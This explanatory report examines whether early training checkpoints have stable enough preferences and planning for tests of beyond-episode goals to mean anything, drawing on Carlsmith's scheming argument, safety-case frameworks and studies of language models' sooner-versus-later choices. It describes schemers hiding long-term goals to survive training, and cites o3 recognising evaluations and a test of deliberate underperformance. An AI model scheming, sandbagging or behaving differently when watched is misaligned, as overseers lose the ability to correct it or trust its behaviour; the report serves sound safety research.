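# Whether early training checkpoints are coherent enough to have measurable goal horizons

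## Why test a model's goals early, and what the objection is

Developers train large AI models over weeks or months and save copies along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, contains the model's weights at that point in training. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Researchers can run a checkpoint like any other model, so they can ask it questions, offer it choices, and compare its answers with those of earlier and later checkpoints.

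Some safety proposals would use early checkpoints to find out what a model is aiming at before it understands that it is in training. The purpose is to learn whether the model cares about anything beyond the short stretch of work that training rewards. The objection is that a model this early in training may not have stable enough goals, or plan well enough, for the answer to mean anything.

### Scheming and the gold coins

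The proposal is part of a debate about scheming. *Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), defines schemers as AI systems that perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, for themselves or for other AIs. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must understand that it is a model in training and what that training rewards (situational awareness). It must also care about consequences after the current training episode ends (a beyond-episode goal), and conclude that doing well in training will give it, or other AIs, the power to advance that goal. Carlsmith's gut estimate was that if ordinary methods were used to train a situationally aware, goal-directed model somewhat above human level, there was about a 25% chance it would be a schemer.

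An episode, in this sense, is the period within which an action's consequences count towards its reward or penalty in training. Carlsmith points out that if training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, no episode could exceed six months, because nothing after that could have affected the model's weights. The episode could also be far shorter. People in the field often use the word more loosely, for a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, which may not match the period that training acts on.

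Carlsmith illustrates the mismatch with a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If the day is the true episode, training puts no pressure on the agent to give. Simple agents did learn to keep the point under policy-gradient training, which strengthens whatever actions earned reward. But Carlsmith also describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Some of those agents learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the method ignored future days' rewards. So before calling a goal "beyond-episode", a developer must find out how long the episode actually is, and can't rely on which unit of training is labeled an episode.

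Suppose training rewards a model for collecting as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The model may learn to value coins in this episode only, or coins over all time. Carlsmith notes that the two goals can earn the same reward if the model has no idea that other episodes exist, or if training seldom offers a chance to trade coins now for coins later. The goals differ in their horizon, which is how far into the future the model's choices are sensitive to consequences for their own sake. A model that gives up a coin in minute two to get five in minute nine has planned ahead, but this doesn't show that it values coins after the ten minutes are up. A model can also have a short horizon without any concept of an episode. For example, a model that aims to give an honest answer, and is indifferent to whatever the answer leads to, has a within-episode goal.

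One reason a model might develop the longer goal, even if training never rewards it, is that goals may not come with time limits by default. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem could learn the goal of getting the problem solved, which doesn't expire after five minutes. But training penalises the longer goal whenever it lowers reward. If the model spends its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it scores badly and training changes it. Carlsmith adds that a model may track time in simulated steps or in tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes, and a limit in those units need not correspond to any fixed limit in calendar time. He takes this as a reason to expect more goals that run past the episode.

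### The case for testing before situational awareness

Once a model whose goal is to collect coins over all time becomes situationally aware, it may behave well during training so that it keeps this goal and can collect coins afterwards. Its good behaviour is then poor evidence about its goal. If researchers offer it a choice between a few coins now and many after the episode, it might take the few now, because waiting would expose its goal and training would then remove it.

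Before that point the model has no such reason, because it does not understand that anyone is evaluating it or that its choices will alter its weights. Researchers can therefore treat its choice as evidence of its goals. If it gives up coins in the episode for more coins later, they can also offer it that trade many times, in varied settings, and penalise it for accepting. This is ordinary adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. Carlsmith writes in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* that a model not playing along with training "will just go for it and get modified".

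Carlsmith proposes an experimental version of the idea in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, the last part of the same report. Researchers would train models on episodes of different lengths, without letting them become situationally aware, and observe how far ahead the models' goals extend. The researchers could then check whether adversarial training keeps that horizon within a chosen limit. His templates are experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model performs competently in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. He also suggests moving some training on human feedback earlier, to shape the model's goals before it becomes situationally aware.

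He did not think this would settle the question. Developers may not think of every long-term goal that earns good reward, and so never train against the ones they miss. They may not know when situational awareness begins. A clean result on an early checkpoint also covers only the goals the model has by then, and a beyond-episode goal can form after awareness, either on its own or because scheming scores well and training happens to lead to it.

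### What a null result would do in a safety case

A null result here means that a test finds no sign of a beyond-episode goal. Developers would want to use such a result in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and their use is moving earlier in the life of AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives reward for the results.

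Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A null result bears on the middle factor because it would support the argument that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a schemer. Balesni and colleagues give evidence of short-term focus as one of the few existing examples of such an argument, but they attach three conditions. Developers must have examined most of the features of training that could plausibly lead to scheming. The absence of warning signs must make scheming improbable in at least some training settings, perhaps ones with weaker models, where scheming is easier to catch. And the finding must carry over from those settings to the training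 run that matters. An early checkpoint is one of these easier settings, so the argument depends largely on the last condition.

In 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought arguments about a model's goals could only support a safety case that rested on something else, such as the model's inability to scheme. Inability is becoming harder to rely on. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a similar case for a Gemini 2.5 coding agent, but anticipates that any future version would drop the inability argument. Safety cases would then depend more on what models are disposed to do. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, names four claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that developers must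 be able to make to continue safely. Two are that training did not incentivise models to subvert their developers and that strong evaluations suggest no propensity to do so.

### The objection

Researchers could take a checkpoint from before situational awareness and offer it three coins now or ten coins after the episode, varying the amounts and delays. If the model never chose to wait, they would like to conclude that it cares only about the episode, but two other explanations would fit the same data.

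An early checkpoint may have no stable preferences to measure. If its choice flips when the options swap places, or when "coins" becomes "points", its answers reflect the order or wording of the question, and averaging many of them doesn't measure a goal. This undermines both alarming and reassuring results, since an apparent preference for later coins could be the same kind of artefact. The model's goals may also change after the test. Carlsmith thinks they may begin as "a tangled mess of local heuristics" and competing impulses, and only later settle into the coherent pursuit of something beyond the episode. An early test could therefore correctly find no long-term goal in a model that develops one a month later.

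Or the checkpoint may be unable to plan. Suppose it prefers more coins, whenever they come, but cannot connect giving up three now with receiving ten later. It would take the three, exactly as a model indifferent to the future would, and it would still have the preference when later training taught it to plan. The checkpoint is safe in a sense, because scheming requires planning, but that safety depends on a weakness that developers are working to remove.

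*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a useful standard to this kind of evidence, which is whether a result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, researchers start with a 30% probability that a checkpoint has a beyond-episode goal. If the goal is there, their test detects it 90% of the time when the model can plan and never when it can't. The test has no false positives. If the checkpoint can certainly plan, a null result lowers the probability of a beyond-episode goal to about 4%. If there is only a 10% chance that it can plan, the same result lowers that probability only to 28%.

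The objection is strongest when it starts from the premise behind early testing, that the model is naive about its training. The most obvious way for a model to be naive about its training is to be naive about nearly everything, so researchers who test earlier checkpoints to be sure of candour have less reason to expect competence. They need a period in training when the model can weigh a delayed reward but does not yet understand its own position. Such a period is possible in principle. Weighing a delayed reward takes general knowledge about time and consequences, while scheming also requires the model to know that it is the one being trained, and a model could acquire the general knowledge first. Experiments would have to show whether real models do, and how long the period lasts.

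Carlsmith recognized this difficulty when he proposed the experiments. He recommended more capable models than earlier goal experiments had used, because some of the new experiments might need models with a sense of time and enough instrumental reasoning to consider questions like "should I sacrifice x gold coins now for y gold coins later?" Throughout his report, he also assumes that models make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, an assumption he said was not innocuous. The objection therefore concerns a condition he had already attached to the experiment and does not refute his proposal. A safety case would have to show that the checkpoint meets this condition.

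### Which stage "early" refers to

How hard that is to show depends on the checkpoint. In this terminology, an early checkpoint is one from before the model becomes situationally aware, but people may mean any of four stages when they speak of testing early.

Both halves of the objection apply fully part-way through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The model has not yet had tasks to complete or coins to collect. The episode is also hard to define. Carlsmith notes that the standard design of language models gives them an incentive in training to prepare for later tokens as well as the next one, so the episode is longer than a single prediction. A preference for "ten coins next year" at this stage may be only a prediction of how a sentence ends.

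A finished base model, which has completed pretraining but had no further tuning, has been trained on a great deal of text about money, delay and planning, so inability is a less likely explanation for a null result. Its preferences could still be unstable, because it continues whatever text it receives, and continuing a miser's diary calls for different choices than continuing a gambler's. It is also less certain to be naive about its own situation. Carlsmith warns that a capable enough pretrained model may already be close to situational awareness because it has absorbed most of the relevant general knowledge. That would leave little time for testing or corrective training.

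The gold-coin story fits early reinforcement learning best, because the model now acts, receives reward, and can acquire a goal with a horizon. If the tasks take many steps, training also builds the planning skill that the test requires. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to quantify which training pressures make a given trait more common during this stage, and researchers might want to track a trait like a longer goal horizon across checkpoints. But reinforcement learning usually starts from a finished base model, so researchers have to test whether the model is naive rather than assume it.

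A pre-release snapshot is a copy of the nearly finished model, so a failure to plan is seldom a plausible explanation for its behavior. But most of the reason for testing early is also gone, because the model may recognize the test. Apollo Research found that models such as OpenAI's o3 explicitly mentioned being evaluated in about 2% of their reasoning traces, and in about 4.5% after training meant to reduce scheming. In one test, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming, after reading that it would not be deployed if the underperformance was discovered. It sometimes graded honestly only because it had correctly worked out that the situation was a test of its alignment.

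## What a model must be able to do before its goal horizon can be measured

Researchers usually infer a goal horizon from intertemporal choices, which are choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger reward later. Economists and psychologists have studied people this way for decades. They can assume that an adult knows what a week is, prefers more money to less, and usually gives the same answer whichever option is listed first. An early checkpoint may meet none of these assumptions, but it will still produce an answer when asked to choose.

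### Value, delay and the indifference point

In the standard model, an option consists of a reward r and a delay t before it arrives. Its value to the chooser is the reward times a weight that depends on the delay:

V = λ(t) · r

The weight λ(t) is the discount function. It equals 1 for an immediate reward and normally falls as the delay grows. The chooser takes whichever option has the higher V. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, apply this model to language models. To estimate a discount rate, they use the hyperbolic form that psychologists often fit to people:

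λ(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

Here k is the discount rate, and a higher k means less patience. Two options are equally attractive when the sooner reward equals the later one after discounting, which happens when

later reward = sooner reward × (1 + kt)

if the sooner reward is immediate. This is the indifference point. At k = 0.013 a day, a typical figure for people in the study that Rios-Sialer and colleagues use as their human benchmark, 10 coins now are worth the same as 23 coins in 100 days, because 1 + 0.013 × 100 = 2.3. At k = 0.005 they are worth the same as 15. An offer of 20 coins in 100 days would therefore separate the two choosers.

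Researchers calculate k from the point where a chooser switches from "now" to "later". If the switch happens when the later reward reaches 23 coins, then k = (23/10 − 1)/100 = 0.013. The questionnaire behind the human figure has 27 such choices, and the scorer picks the k that fits the most answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also search for the switching point directly, by holding the sooner amount and the delay fixed and adjusting the later amount until the answer changes. If the model still chooses the sooner amount when the later one is 20 times as large, they record that they found no switching point.

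A discount rate is not yet a goal horizon. The hyperbolic curve never reaches zero. At k = 0.013, a reward ten years away keeps about 2% of its value, so a large enough reward would still be worth waiting for. A goal that covers only an episode of length T has a different shape:

λ(t) = 1 if t ≤ T, and 0 if t > T

A model with an episode-limited goal is perfectly patient until the episode ends, but no number of coins will make it wait longer. If researchers only offered it rewards within the episode, they would estimate k at zero and call it extremely patient, and if every later reward fell after the episode, they would call it extremely impatient. Both tests would miss the boundary. To find it, researchers have to look for a delay at which the model's choices change sharply, and check whether it coincides with the end of the episode.

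A discount curve can also fall because the chooser doubts that later rewards will arrive. If an offer has a 1% chance of lapsing each day, a reward 100 days away arrives only about 37% of the time, so even a perfectly patient chooser would want about 27 coins then to give up 10 now. Carlsmith makes the related point that some people discount the future only because it is uncertain or outside their control. A researcher measuring a goal horizon therefore has to distinguish caring less about later rewards from doubting that they will arrive.

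### What the formula takes for granted

The formula gives a usable measurement only if the model can represent delay, link an action to its later result, rank outcomes, keep that ranking when the wording changes, and act on the ranking. A model can lack one of these abilities whatever its goal is. Depending on which one it lacks, the result can look like a short horizon or a long one.

A model represents delay if it treats "at step 5" and "at step 50" as different in a way that can affect its choice. This is hard to check with a question about preference, because a very patient model and one that ignores the delay may both take the larger reward, so the question needs a right answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offer a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions tell the model to choose whatever brings the greatest benefit within a stated time.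 If that time is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive, so taking the larger sum is a mistake whatever the model prefers. Limits of exactly six months or ten years are less informative, because the model could match the number in the instruction to the number in an option. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) reports that the models that failed its tests recommended action every time, without checking whether the deadline still allowed it.

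The model must also connect the choice it makes now with the coins that arrive later. A written question makes most of this connection for the model by stating that option B brings 30 coins at step 50. In a game, the model might have to discover that pulling a lever opens a vault 45 steps later, then leave the nearer coins alone while it waits. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use a forced choice between two stated options partly because this separates preference from effort, attention and planning. This format suits an early checkpoint, which may be able to compare two offers long before it can carry out a plan. But a model that chooses the later reward in a written question may be unable to wait for it in a game. This limits what the format can show about scheming, because a scheming model would have to carry out its plan.

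To rank outcomes, a model should at least prefer 30 coins to 10 when both arrive at the same step. Its preferences must also be consistent across delays. Suppose it prefers 10 coins at step 5 to 20 at step 30, 20 at step 30 to 30 at step 50, and 30 at step 50 to 10 at step 5. No discount function can produce these choices, because the first option would need a higher value than itself. A researcher could still fit a curve to the answers and report the closest discount parameter k, but it wouldn't describe a goal.

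A model must rank the options the same way when the prompt changes but what is on offer does not. In their deadline test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues present each choice in both orders, label the options in two ways, and vary the surrounding story, so that the model chooses as an individual in one version and on behalf of a committee in another. The change of story could legitimately affect the answer, because a committee may have different interests. But if the answer changes when the labels "a" and "b" are swapped for "x" and "y", which should make no difference, the researcher learns something about how the model handles labels and very little about how it values the future.

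Finally, the ranking has to control what the model does. A model can represent information about time without using it to choose. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found internal activity that ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries, yet under a deadline the model's choices largely followed the order of the options. Questionnaires have a related problem. Their discounting test told models to answer as a 35-year-old adult with a stable job, or as a person in treatment for heroin use. That suits a study of whether models can imitate people, but the answers may describe the character rather than the model, and the payoffs were hypothetical. A choice that affects what the model collects in its environment is better evidence about its own goals, although it requires more planning from the model.

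### Two trials and four models

A small experiment illustrates these requirements. Researchers train several models on a coin-collecting game in which every episode ends at step 100. At the start of an episode, they offer each model a choice. In trial 1, the choice is between 10 coins at step 5 and 30 coins at step 50. In trial 2, it is between 10 coins at step 50 and 30 coins in the next episode. They run each trial twice, swapping the order of the options. For now, assume that the game has made clear to the models that a next episode exists.

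A competent model that cares only about coins in the current episode waits in trial 1, because all the coins on offer arrive in that episode and 30 is more than 10. In trial 2 it takes the 10, because coins in the next episode are worth nothing to it. An equally competent model that wants coins over all time waits in both trials.

The remaining two models are not competent. One cannot represent delay, meaning that coins promised for later don't affect its choice, so it always takes the nearer offer. The other picks whichever offer the researchers list first. They list the later reward first in half the runs, so it waits half the time.

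| Model | Waits in trial 1 (within the episode) | Waits in trial 2 (across its end) |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, cares only about the episode | Always | Never |
| Competent, has a beyond-episode goal | Always | Always |
| Cannot represent delay | Never | Never |
| Picks whatever comes first | Half the time | Half the time |

Trial 2 tests what matters for safety, but on its own it can't distinguish the episode-only model from the one that cannot represent delay, because both take the 10 coins every time. Researchers who ran only trial 2 could report that neither model showed a beyond-episode goal, although the second may be unable to respond to a distant offer.

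Trial 1 is a control for competence. A model with a short horizon waits when the larger reward comes inside the episode (trial 1) but not when it comes after the episode ends (trial 2). Waiting in trial 1 shows that the model can give up a smaller reward for a larger, later one when it cares about both, so a refusal in trial 2 is much harder to attribute to a general inability to wait.

Each trial needs to be run in both orders because a model that always picks the first option could otherwise look like any of the others. If the later reward always came second, this model would never wait and would seem unable to represent delay. If the later reward came first in trial 1 and second in trial 2, it would reproduce the short-horizon signature. Researchers should also report the two orders separately, because a model that picks by position and one that chooses at random would both wait half the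 time on average. Four choices are too few, since random answers would produce the signature one time in sixteen. The researchers would need to repeat the trials with different amounts and delays.

The two trials are flawed because trial 2 requires a longer wait. A model that can follow a consequence for 50 steps but not for 100 would wait in the first and refuse in the second, whatever it cared about. A model that discounts rewards by a constant percentage per step could do the same. A better test offers two choices. The first is between 10 coins at step 50 and 30 at step 95. The second is between 10 coins at step 60 and 30 at step 105, which is the fifth step of the next episode. The extra wait is 45 steps in both, and the later rewards are almost equally far away. The constant-rate discounter would treat the two choices alike, and a hyperbolic discounter would wait in both, whatever its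 discount parameter k. If a model waits until step 95 but not until step 105, the end of the episode is a far more likely reason than the length of the delay.

A model that refuses at step 105 may still want coins over all time but doubt that the next episode's coins will arrive. If it thinks they have only a 10% chance of arriving, it would value the offer of 30 coins at 3 and take the 10. Researchers can test for this by raising the offer to 200 coins, which are worth 20 at the same odds, so the model should now wait. A model with no concern for the next episode would refuse however large the offer. The researchers can also let the model see that promised coins do arrive, but this creates another problem when the coins arrive in another episode.

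The experiment can also produce false positives, because a model that reads the amounts but ignores the delays will choose 30 over 10 in both trials, just like a model with a beyond-episode goal. A version of the earlier deadline test can distinguish the two. In this version, a gate closes at step 20 unless the model has paid 10 coins, and all later coins, including the promised 30, are behind it. A competent model that wants coins over all time takes the 10 coins at step 5 and pays, while a model that only compares amounts chooses the 30 and never reaches them.

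All this depends on knowing where the episode ends. Carlsmith suggests that every future training process might need an analysis of its "temporal horizon", in which developers state how long the episodes are. His proposal to train models on episodes of different lengths would also help. If the cutoff in the models' choices moved from step 100 to step 200 when the episode length doubled, that would be good evidence that episode length had set the cutoff. If it stayed at step 100, that would suggest some other cause, such as a limit on how far ahead the models can plan.

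### Steps, tokens and hours

The coin game measures time in steps, which, as Carlsmith warned, may not match calendar time. Training may pause and restart, a simulation may run at different speeds, and a user may take a day to answer a message. His example is a model that learns to finish an assistant's task within 100 clicks or keystrokes. A hundred clicks take less than two minutes at one per second, but more than four days at one per hour. Likewise, a discount rate k per step can't be converted to a k per day until someone specifies how long a step takes.

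Language models in particular are poor at judging calendar time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The median estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 was about six times too long, and the older GPT-4o overestimated by a factor of 3.6. The estimates from two smaller open models had no significant correlation with the actual times. The models seemed to base their estimates on how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the task labeled harder finished sooner, GPT-5 identified the slower task only twice.

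Garikaparthi attributes this to models processing tokens without directly observing the time that passes between them. Generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and nothing in the prompt indicates which. Having done the task didn't help much either. GPT-4o reported that multi-step jobs had taken 30 seconds when they had run for ten minutes.

This affects models' behavior as well as their estimates. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job. Both agents ran on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model OpenAI had tuned for conversation. They had four to six minutes, and each message used up time as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and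 in 32% when they were also told the time left at each turn. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a set time, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

The turn-limited runs serve the same purpose as trial 1 in the coin game. They show that the agents could negotiate and could respond to a limit given in a unit they could count. The time limits were also feasible. Agents told only the initial limit averaged 93 words a message, so five messages would take just over three minutes.

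The agents still failed in two-thirds of negotiations when they could see the time left, so a missing clock doesn't fully explain their failures. Sehgal and colleagues also caution that the improvement from 4% to 32% might come partly from making the deadline more prominent. In follow-up tests on several models, verbal cues of urgency sometimes worked better than a numerical countdown, while repeating the total limit did not reliably help. Researchers measuring a horizon should therefore expect how they express a delay to affect the result, even when its length stays the same.

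It makes sense to test an early checkpoint first in the unit of time used in its training. If a model learned to collect coins within 100 steps, it may not understand an offer of "30 coins in an hour", so a refusal would be weak evidence of how far ahead its concern extends. An offer of coins at step 95 or step 105 is a fairer test. Researchers can then express the same delays in other units and see whether the cutoff stays in the same place. Carlsmith also suggests experiments on how a model's sense of time carries over from one environment to another. Until someone has run them on the model in question, a finding that it doesn't care beyond step 100 supports only a claim about steps. The same model might pursue its goal for months if each step took a day.

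### Asking about the next episode

Trial 2 assumed that the models knew there would be another episode. An early checkpoint may not know this. If researchers offer it coins in the next episode, it may refuse because it doesn't care about those coins or because it doesn't understand the offer. To find out which, researchers have to teach it something about its situation, but early testing was meant to examine the model before it had learned too much about that.

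Some of this knowledge is more dangerous than the rest. A model has a clear reason to hide a long-term goal only if it realises that researchers will change it for choosing to wait. It can know that it is in training without realising this, and it can learn that more coins will be available after a break without knowing that it is in training. Carlsmith notes that researchers can study the components of situational awareness separately. They might test whether a model can tell apart inputs from different stages of training, or whether it can apply to itself a general statement about how training rewards models of its type. They could therefore teach a checkpoint that coins will still be available after step 100, then check that it has not also acquired the more dangerous knowledge.

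How researchers teach it also matters, because the obvious method may create the long-term goal they are looking for. That method is to let the model wait for the next episode's coins and reward it when they arrive. Training then rewards a choice for what happens in the next game, which makes the episode longer. Carlsmith similarly worries that training a model on tasks that require situational awareness makes it harder to know whether that ability would have appeared naturally.

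A safer method is to explain the next episode in the prompt, or to show the model examples in which the coins arrive, without updating its weights. The researchers can do this with a copy of the checkpoint and then discard it, so the main training run continues from a model that never saw the explanation. This only works if the model can learn from what it reads or observes during a single run. A simple game-playing agent may not be able to, and a half-trained language model may do it unreliably. The researchers would first have to teach the model another new rule in the same way, such as a change in a coin's value, and confirm that its choices change accordingly.

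The researchers could also avoid the subject of episodes by making the game longer. The model trained on 100 steps now plays for 200, and they offer it 10 coins at step 60 or 30 at step 105. If it waits for rewards at step 95 but not for those at step 105, it seems to care only about rewards within the length of a training episode. If it waits for both, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may want coins over all time or only until the game ends, whenever that is. The second goal never extended past an episode during training, and it might not extend past the end of the longer game.

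Even a half-trained language model has processed text about next week and next year, so it can discuss delays far longer than any training episode. But it can have information about later dates without having any about later episodes. If training rewards the model separately for each conversation, the equivalent of trial 1 is whether it will ask a dull clarifying question now to give a better answer three messages later. The equivalent of trial 2 is whether it will give a worse answer now to gain something in a different conversation. Asking the model to choose between $10 today and $23 in 100 days is far easier, but it tests neither.

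## How consistently language models choose between sooner and later

Most of the evidence on how language models weigh the present against the future comes from written questions about money. Researchers can use these questions to test whether a model has stable preferences about time, but not whether its goals extend to the next episode. If even a fully trained model's answer depends on which sum is listed first, an early checkpoint is unlikely to be more consistent.

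### Choosing under a deadline

The largest test is the deadline experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who gave 30 models the same 960 prompts. Each prompt offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set no deadline, and the others set one of nine deadlines between one month and 50 years. The prompts cover every combination of these ten deadline conditions with the three larger sums, eight versions of the surrounding story, two styles of label and two orders.

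Only deadlines of one, two and five years count toward the coherence score, when only the smaller, sooner sum arrives in time. Deadlines of six months and ten years are left out because a model could choose by matching numbers. At one or three months, neither sum arrives in time, and at 20 or 50 years both do, so taking the larger one shows only that the model prefers more money to less.

Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 all scored about 100%. Most of the open-weight models with around four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 24%, and a later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored about 50%.

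A score of 50% looks like guessing, but there is a way to check. Suppose a model takes the later sum with probability p when it comes first in the list and probability q when it comes second. If its answers are otherwise independent, the chance that it gives the same answer in both orders is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a model guesses, p and q are both one half, and it gives the same answer in half the pairs. If it always takes the first option, p is 1 and q is 0, and it never gives the same answer in a pair. Both models would score 50% on coherence. At a two-year deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave the same answer in 0% of pairs.

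In each table cell, the first figure is how often the model chose the ten-year sum, and the second is how often it gave the same answer in both orders.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 98% | 96% / 92% | 94% / 92% | 88% / 92% |
| 6 months | 14% / 73% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 1 year | 55% / 23% | 47% / 6% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
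| 2 years | 82% / 65% | 50% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1% / 98% |
| 5 years | 92% / 83% | 53% / 6% | 0% / 100% | 3% / 94% |
| 10 years | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 years | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 98% | 82% / 73% |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared each model's answers with eight simple rules, and "take the first option" best matched the answers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 at these deadlines. Without a deadline, the same model gave the same answer in 92% of pairs and nearly always chose to wait. A researcher who checked its consistency only on prompts without a deadline would have called it patient and stable. The consistency check therefore has to use the same kind of choice as the horizon test, because a model that passes on an easier question may still fail on a harder one.

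The two Qwen models also show how a coherence score could mislead someone comparing checkpoints. The score rises from 24% in the older version to 50% in the newer one, even though the newer model's choices no longer track the deadline. For deadlines of six months or more, the older model chose the ten-year sum more often as the deadline got longer, including at two years, when that sum could not arrive in time. The newer model lost this graded response and followed the order of the options instead. Its score rose because the first option is right half the time.

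Both of these are finished models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test Qwen3-4B-Base, which was pretrained but not tuned further and so would have been closer to an early checkpoint. Without it, their results can't show whether the order effect comes from pretraining or from later tuning.

### Averages and fixed rules

Order effects can also produce an apparent preference where a model has hardly any. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the ten-year sum 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took it 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first. Averaged over both orders, the rates were 62% for Haiku and 55% for Sonnet, which on their own would suggest a mild willingness to wait.

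Haiku and Sonnet did well when they had a deadline of one to five years, so their weakness is the reverse of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's. A problem with a deadline has a right answer, but without a deadline a model can rely only on its own preference, and these two seem not to have had much of one. Measuring goal horizons also means testing a model's preferences, where there is no right answer. A high score on deadline problems therefore shows that a model can reason about delay, or at least appear to, but not whether it has a stable preference.

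Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reason about delay. The models took the ten-year sum at most 3% of the time at every deadline shorter than ten years, and 99% of the time when the deadline was ten years. The researchers attribute this to a fixed rule of taking the short-term option whenever the deadline is less than ten years.

The sharp step is weak evidence for that reading, because a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten years, when the larger sum arrives and the right answer changes. The results at 20 and 50 years are more informative. Both sums arrive by then and the larger one is plainly better, but Haiku and Sonnet went back to following the order of the options. Opus 4.7 took the larger sum at least 97% of the time in either order, so it may have used a rule or reasoned. An experiment could distinguish the two by delivering the larger sum after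 four years instead of ten. The step should move to four years if the model reasons and stay at ten if it follows a fixed rule.

GPT-5.4 showed a different sign of weighing money against time. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year sum 62.5% of the time when that sum was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or $500,000. This is reasonable, because someone who invested the $20,000 received after six months would need a return of about 18% a year to have $100,000 by year ten, and about 33% to have $300,000. The Qwen models' answers barely changed with the amount. Even GPT-5.4 was less reliable with a 50-year deadline, giving the same answer in only 73% of pairs.

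### One model, several discount rates

If a model has a discount rate, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's rate in two ways, each time telling the model to answer as an adult with a stable job. The 27-item questionnaire gave k = 0.0025 a day, about a fifth of the human figure of 0.013. Their search for the switching point on each item gave a median of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076.

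To give up $10 today for a payment in 100 days, a chooser with the questionnaire's rate would want $12.50, compared with $28 at the search's median rate and $86 at its mean rate. The model is much more patient than people when measured by the questionnaire, but less patient when measured by the search. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no human results for the search, so people might look less consistent on it too.

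This did not show up in the questionnaire, where a single value of k fitted 89% of the model's answers. But a model that took the later sum almost every time would fit a low k almost perfectly, even if it ignored the amounts and the delays. The search is a harder test because it changes the amount until the model has to change its answer.

The model chose less consistently when it wrote out its reasoning first. The search found a switching point on 26 of the 27 items without written reasoning, but on only 10 with it. In one case the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week and wrote that immediate money is useful for "immediate needs or opportunities". Earlier, when the later sum was $85, it had also mentioned inflation, which has little effect over seven days.

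In some runs the reasoning contradicted the answer. When Qwen3-4B was offered $14 today or $280 in 19 days, its reasoning favored the $14, but its answer was "later". It also chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, then chose to wait when the later sum rose to $925, even though its reasoning gave nearly the same argument for taking the money today both times. The larger Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, with the explanation that waiting might help with impulse control.

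These examples come from runs in which the models played a person in treatment for heroin use. The role could explain unusual impatience, or the 8B model's unusual self-restraint, but not why a model would argue for one option and choose the other. The models' reasoning in these runs was no more reliable than their choices, so researchers who find an early checkpoint's choices erratic may not be able to learn its preferences from its reasoning either.

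### Fitting a curve to the choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reported orderly discounting in *Utility Engineering*, a broader study of whether models' preferences are coherent. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now, and they used these estimates to derive a discount curve.

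Mazeika and colleagues then compared how well two curves fit the models' choices. An exponential curve falls by the same percentage every month, while a hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then flattens out. If both fall to half their starting value at 12 months, the exponential curve is at about 3% at 60 months and the hyperbolic curve is at about 17%. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve closely, as people's often do. The larger the model, the better the hyperbolic curve fit and the worse the exponential one did. The researchers conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future.

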